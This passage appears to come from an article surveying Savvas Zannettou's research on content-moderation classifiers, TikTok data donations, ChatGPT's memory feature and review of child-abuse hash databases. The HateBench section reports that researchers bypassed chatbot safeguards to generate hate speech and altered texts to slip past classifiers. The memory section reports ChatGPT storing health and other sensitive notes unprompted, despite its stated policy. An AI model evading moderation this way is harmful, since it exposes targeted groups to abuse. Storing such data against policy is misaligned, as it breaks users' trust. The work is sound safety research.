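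An F1 score depends partly on the share of images that are unsafe, so a lower score on AI-generated images does not by itself show that they are harder to judge. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If 500 of 1,000 images are unsafe, it flags 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, and its F1 score is 0.8. If only 200 are unsafe, it flags 160 correctly and 160 wrongly, and its score falls to 0.62, although the classifier is no worse. Across all categories, the shares of unsafe images were fairly similar (36% of the real images and 44% of the AI-generated ones), but the gap could be larger within a single category.

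Qu and colleagues got around this difficulty with a small experiment. They took real images that Q16, NudeNet or NSFW_Detector had correctly judged unsafe, and edited them in steps to look more like typical AI output. After they discarded edits that had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 edited versions remained. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the edits became stronger. Because the team had started with images that the classifiers got right, accuracy could only fall, but the decline with stronger edits is reasonable evidence that the look of AI-generated images is part of the problem.

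The tools detected hateful images poorly, whatever the images' origin. Q16 had the best overall score in this category, at only 0.533. It missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Both missed 58 of the same hateful images, including the Happy Merchant, a caricature that Zannettou and his co-authors had found to be widespread on /pol/ in 2018.

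GPT-4V was the best classifier overall, but checking 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20, too much for a platform that receives millions. The team therefore trained a free alternative, PerspectiveVision, on their own labelled images. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4V on average across five outside datasets, with a clearer lead on one made up of AI-generated images (0.675 to 0.577). Their main advice to platforms and developers is to include AI-generated images when training classifiers. This training would need repeating, because most of the AI-generated images in UnsafeBench came from Stable Diffusion and newer generators produce images that look different. GPT-4V is also an old model now, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

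*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) covers a harder case, in which a user asks for a series of images that are hateful only when read together as a story. A classifier that checks each image separately could approve all of them.

### Checking the text classifiers

AI companies also used Perspective and similar tools to check their models. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tools recognise AI-written hate speech. They asked six language models for text about 34 identity groups, such as religions, nationalities and sexual orientations, with the models' safeguards both working and bypassed. Three authors labelled the answers by hand. Excluding refusals, 3,641 of the 7,838 texts were hateful. With safeguards working, 14% of the answers were hateful, compared with 61% when the safeguards were bypassed.

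They tested eight classifiers, and the best, TweetHate, scored 0.864 overall. Perspective scored 0.821. (The score here is the average of two F1 scores, one for hateful and one for harmless text.) But all eight did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, as these four show:

| Classifier | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
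| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| TweetHate (TweetNLP) | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that existing classifiers probably cannot identify hate speech from more capable models. But by their own figures, Perspective's score fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it wrongly flagged more harmless texts. It classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly, down from 82% for GPT-3.5. Given the number of texts of each kind, its score of 0.621 for GPT-4 is possible only if it detected about 98% of the hateful texts, slightly more than the roughly 94% it detected for GPT-3.5.

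Perspective probably flagged many of GPT-4's harmless texts because they contained profanity. More than half of them did, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and some were enthusiastic compliments. A platform that deleted everything Perspective flagged would have removed many friendly posts about the groups it wanted to protect.

The evidence that classifiers do worse on text from newer models is also weak. It rests on one comparison, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and TweetHate's performance hardly declined. Seven of the eight classifiers still did better on GPT-4's text than on a sample of human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the other four in the test are just as dated, so HateBench can't show how well today's classifiers handle text from today's models. Other researchers can use its labelled texts and procedure to test that.

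Performance also varied by target. On AI-written text, Perspective scored 0.933 for texts about Christians and 0.667 for texts about gay people.

The classifiers were more vulnerable to deliberate evasion. The team altered 120 hateful texts that Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all caught, and the most effective method got about 97% of them past each classifier. Some of the altered texts had lost their hateful meaning, so that figure is too high. In a stricter version of the test, at least 95% of the texts the team checked were still hateful, and the success rate was 85% to 96%. Before publication, Shen and colleagues sent their draft to OpenAI, Jigsaw (the Google unit behind Perspective) and the developers of the open classifiers. OpenAI and Jigsaw acknowledged it.

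They advise developers to keep retraining classifiers on text from new models, to include altered texts in the training, and to watch for users who submit many nearly identical messages in a row. They recommend that platforms hire people to try to defeat the classifier before others do, and assign more human moderators to posts about groups for which it performs poorly. The last suggestion fits the results for Perspective best, because its errors on GPT-4's text were mostly false alarms. A more sensitive classifier would produce more of these, whereas a moderator can usually tell a compliment that contains a swear word from an insult.

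## TU Delft: a research group, audits of TikTok and ChatGPT, and the 2026 award

Zannettou joined TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management in 2021 or 2022 and is an assistant professor there. He remains an associated researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, according to TU Delft, and some members of his research group work in Saarbrücken.

The group, CySafe Lab, measures harm on online platforms and develops ways to reduce it. It lists four doctoral researchers. At TU Delft, Vahid Rahimzadeh works on AI methods for security and online safety, and Nicolò Fontana works on hate speech, illegal content and moderation. At the Max Planck Institute, Moonis Ali studies online harm to minors and Breno Matos studies harm from generative AI. Zannettou and Anja Feldmann jointly supervise Ali and Matos.

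The lab also works with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a European Commission body that helps enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how platforms handle harmful content. The lab describes this work only as "ongoing engagement", so the lab's influence on enforcement is hard to judge. In the Netherlands, it works with ATKM, the authority that orders providers to remove terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, and with Offlimits, a hotline that assesses reports of such material. Both took part in one of the studies below.

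### Rejections, then grants

Zannettou keeps a public log of his professional news that includes rejections as well as acceptances and awards. He writes that he wants to give a better picture of an academic career and to help early-stage researchers understand that "rejection is normal". Between January and September 2024 he logged six accepted papers and 12 rejections. A paper can be rejected several times before a conference accepts it, so the 12 rejections may involve fewer than 12 papers.

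By April 2024, funders had rejected all seven of his grant applications, and he responded to the seventh rejection with "We scale!" He had sent three applications to NWO (the Dutch Research Council), two to the EU's Marie Curie programme, and one each to Meta and Google.

NWO later funded EGOS (Effective Governance for cybersecurity and Online Safety), which studies how well the current content moderation system works. EU law obliges platforms to act against harmful content, but their tools can also remove legitimate posts. According to Radboud University's *OO&R and Pieter Wolters receive two grants from the NWO*, the team is Pieter Wolters and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius from Radboud, and Zannettou and Carlos Hernandez Gañán from TU Delft. The grant will help pay for a doctoral researcher in law, who will study how to put the moderation duties into practice. CySafe Lab also names Google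 Trust & Safety as a funder. Google had rejected Zannettou's Trust & Safety proposal in 2023.

### From a legal request to a dataset

Public posts don't show which videos TikTok recommends to a particular person or whether that person watches them. Earlier researchers often studied this with automated accounts, which don't behave much like people. TikTok keeps records of what real users watch, and researchers can obtain them through data donation.

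Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The user asks the platform for their records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and the platform has a month to respond. TikTok users make the request in the app's settings and can download a file a few days later.
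2. The user opens the file on the researchers' donation website. Before anything leaves the user's device, the site deletes profile details, private messages, IP addresses and purchases.
3. The user chooses what else to leave out. Only the viewing history was compulsory. The team paid $5 for it, $1 for most other types of record, such as likes or searches, and $4 for an optional survey.
4. The researchers look for fraud. They compared all the donations and found 31 copies or near-copies, which people had sent from different email addresses to get paid twice. They also checked that the videos in each file existed.
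5. The researchers add what the file lacks. TikTok's viewing history gives only a link and a start time for each video, so the team collected public details, such as length, for 4.1 million of the 4.9 million different videos. They estimated viewing time from the gap between one start and the next. If someone starts a 20-second video at noon and another 15 seconds later, they watched 75% of the first. The team treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks.

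### What TikTok users watched

The team recruited 347 people through Twitter and Facebook in January and February 2022, and their files contained 9.2 million video views. The team aimed its recruitment at the United States, but 52% of the participants were in Africa and only 3% in Europe. The team suspects that the payments attracted more people in places where the money could buy more. Since 91% of participants were also 34 or younger, the results describe this group and not TikTok's users in general.

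A typical participant watched about 90 videos a day, for 27 minutes, and participants watched 45% of videos to the end. They responded differently to accounts they followed and accounts they did not:

| | Accounts they followed | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all views | 10% | 90% |
| Videos watched to the end | 38–42% | 44–46% |
| Videos liked, at first and after 120 days | 12%, 18% | 6%, 12% |
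| Median plays per video across TikTok | 85,000 | 755,000 |

Participants were more likely to finish videos from strangers but more likely to "like" those from accounts they followed. The play counts suggest this is because TikTok can pick a stranger's video from among the most popular on the whole platform, while a followed account may belong to a friend, whose videos people like out of friendship. The average number of accounts participants followed rose from 40 on the first day to 350 after 120 days, yet these accounts' share of their viewing stayed at about 10%. TikTok therefore seems to limit how much of the feed a user can fill by following people.

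Over the same period, average daily viewing grew from 107 videos to more than 200, and from 29 minutes to more than 50. The share of videos watched to the end hardly changed, although Zannettou and colleagues had expected it to rise as TikTok learned what people liked. They suggest that interest in short videos may be hard to predict, or that TikTok deliberately mixes in videos people will skip because this keeps them scrolling, an effect they compare with gambling.

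We can't tell from the data which is right, and a stable share doesn't necessarily mean the recommendations are poor. At 45%, an increase from 107 to 200 videos a day means the number people watched to the end nearly doubled, from about 48 to 90.

The growth in viewing is also less certain than it looks, because the first day in a file may not be the person's first day on TikTok. None of the 347 files had a view from before 26 July 2020, although TikTok was the most downloaded app of that year. Also, 40 followed accounts is a lot for a new user. TikTok had probably deleted or withheld older records. Every participant was still using TikTok when they donated their data, so people who had lost interest and left are missing, which makes average use appear to grow faster.

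The paper argues that TikTok should turn on screen-time reminders by default, as long as they do not limit users' freedom to choose. At the time, users had to turn them on themselves. This is one of the clearer policy positions in Zannettou's work, but the study did not test whether reminders reduce viewing.

Zannettou and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems continued to study TikTok's recommendations. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), a team led by Karan Vombatkere used records from real users and automated accounts to model how the feed adapts to a person. Sepehr Mousavi led an audit of the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending a video, which received an honourable mention at ICWSM 2024. Such audits may need to be repeated often, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier ones are hard to reproduce and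 their findings soon go out of date.

### Can researchers trust the files?

Every file in the 2022 donations was missing two months of likes. The team suspected a technical fault at TikTok and called for checks on whether platforms hand over everything they should. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) carried out such a check on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*. Zannettou was the last of the paper's nine authors.

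They programmed automated accounts to watch short videos in about 30 sessions per platform, logged what the accounts did, and compared the logs with the files the platforms supplied. TikTok's files contained every view, and YouTube's contained 99.5%. Instagram's files left out everything the accounts had watched in Reels, its short-video feed, so a researcher could not repeat the TikTok study there.

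The files also covered very different periods. YouTube supplied a user's whole viewing history and Instagram two weeks at most. TikTok gave some people about 180 days and others about 455, even within the same country. These files were from late 2024, but they support the suspicion that the 2022 files had lost their early months. Researchers should therefore compare TikTok users only over a period that all their files cover.

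The GDPR requires companies to tell users who ask why they collect each type of data, how long they keep it and who else receives it. None of the three platforms included any of this information in its files. Karnam and colleagues also built a browser extension, Know Your Data, that lets people request and download their data with one click and view it as charts. This could make the first step of a data donation easier.

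### What ChatGPT remembers

The same legal right covers conversations with chatbots. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories, which contained 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. The share of conversations in which a participant followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Participants also increasingly discussed their health and treated ChatGPT as a companion.

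In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) used the histories of 80 of these people to study ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores notes about a user for later conversations. The files record each memory update, so the team could trace a note back to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

Users had asked for only 4% of the notes, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The team identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "add to memory". The examples they give are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if the true share were twice as high, ChatGPT would still have started more than nine in ten notes. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted.

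OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues report that 28% of notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, which they see as conflicting with this policy. But that definition includes names, and few people would call it a breach of trust for a chatbot to remember their name. A better test is the GDPR's "special categories", such as health, religion and ethnic origin. These appeared in 7% of notes, or roughly 140, and 35% of participants had a note about their health.

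That 7% is uncertain because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the labelling. When two authors checked 100 notes by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The policy clearly fails sometimes, but the study doesn't show exactly how often.

The team also found psychological information in 52% of notes. One recorded a user's fear of failure when making career decisions, but most were less intimate. Of the psychological notes, 73% concerned "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals.

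The paper's main figure on the notes' accuracy is that 84% were "directly grounded" in what users had written. It is based on how many of a note's words also appear somewhere in the user's messages or earlier notes, which is an easy test to pass when the history is long. When each note is compared only with the message that prompted it, the figure falls to 47%.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared the meaning of each note with the user's history. It classified 77% of notes as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Someone who asked for bands similar to Nirvana, for example, got a note that they liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

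Dash and colleagues then built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what a chatbot might store and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would turn a statement that the user needs to quit cannabis into a general question about how to quit. In a test on about 36 messages, two authors judged that the answers remained useful in 87% to 91% of cases, depending on the version of the tool. The result is promising, but the test was very small, and users who want personal advice would lose some of the benefit of the memory feature.

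### Do three checks make a list of illegal images reliable?

Platforms find known child sexual abuse images by comparing uploads with databases of hashes of images that experts have judged illegal. Some databases use perceptual hashes, as the 2018 meme study did, to also catch altered copies. Platforms remove matches without another human check, so one harmless picture in a database can lead to wrongful removals on many services. Many organisations therefore require three reviewers to agree before adding an image, but this takes time and exposes more people to disturbing material.

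In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (2026), Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou examined whether the third check is worth it. The paper grew out of Melissa Rottier's master's thesis at TU Delft, with Zannettou as a mentor. With ATKM's help, the team interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, including Offlimits, Interpol and the Dutch police. No one on the team saw the illegal material.

Of the five organisations that ran databases, two required three votes, one adjusted the number to the difficulty of the image, and one set no procedure for its members. The fifth had switched from three votes to two after finding that the third added little. The experts split evenly on whether two checks or three should be the rule. All 14 spoke of the psychological strain of the work.

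The team also ran an experiment with the Dutch police, using 2,031 images and videos that one police reviewer had already classified. Two other reviewers classified about half of them without seeing earlier votes, and the rest with those votes visible. They agreed with each other on 89.4% of files in the first group and 97.1% in the second. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.67 to 0.89.

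Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because extra reviewers help only to the extent that they judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly marks one harmless image in 20 as illegal. If they make their mistakes independently, all three will be wrong about only one harmless image in 8,000, but if the second and third always follow the first, all three will be wrong about one in 20. Rottier and colleagues warn that visible votes may have had some of this effect. The two groups also contained different images, so part of the difference in agreement may be because the second group was easier to judge.

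The reviewers could see earlier votes but did not always follow them. All three agreed on 91.6% of files. The two later reviewers agreed with each other on 97.1%, so they must have both disagreed with the first on about 5.5%. Two checks would have left many of these files in dispute, and a third can help settle them.

In a follow-up discussion, the reviewers gave several reasons for disagreeing. Some images looked harmless on their own but belonged to a known series of abuse images, which only one reviewer had recognised. In others, they could not be sure of a person's age. A third reviewer helps with the first problem if they know the series, but helps less with age, because all three may make the same mistake.

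The experiment can't show how many images end up in a database by mistake. It counted a classification as correct when three reviewers agreed, so it couldn't detect an error that all three shared. It gives good reason to hide earlier votes, and it fits the view of several experts that clear cases need fewer checks and ambiguous ones more. Fewer checks on clear cases would also spare reviewers some exposure.

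Careful checking of the database does not prevent errors in matching. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against EU proposals to scan private messages, had 594 signatories on 1 December 2026. It argues that people can easily evade the perceptual hashes now in wide use, or exploit them to make innocent users look guilty. If so, a platform could flag a harmless picture even when every entry in the database is correct.

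### The 2026 award

In 2026 ICWSM gave Zannettou its Adamic-Glance Distinguished Early Career Award, given to one person a year for creative and rigorous research on important social questions. The citation, in ICWSM's *Adamic-Glance Distinguished Early Career Award 2026* (2026), credits him with pioneering ways to measure online harm as it changes and with auditing platforms' AI-driven algorithms in real use. It also praises his "ethical, post-API data access approaches and datasets". "Post-API" refers to the loss of the platforms' free data interfaces, or APIs.
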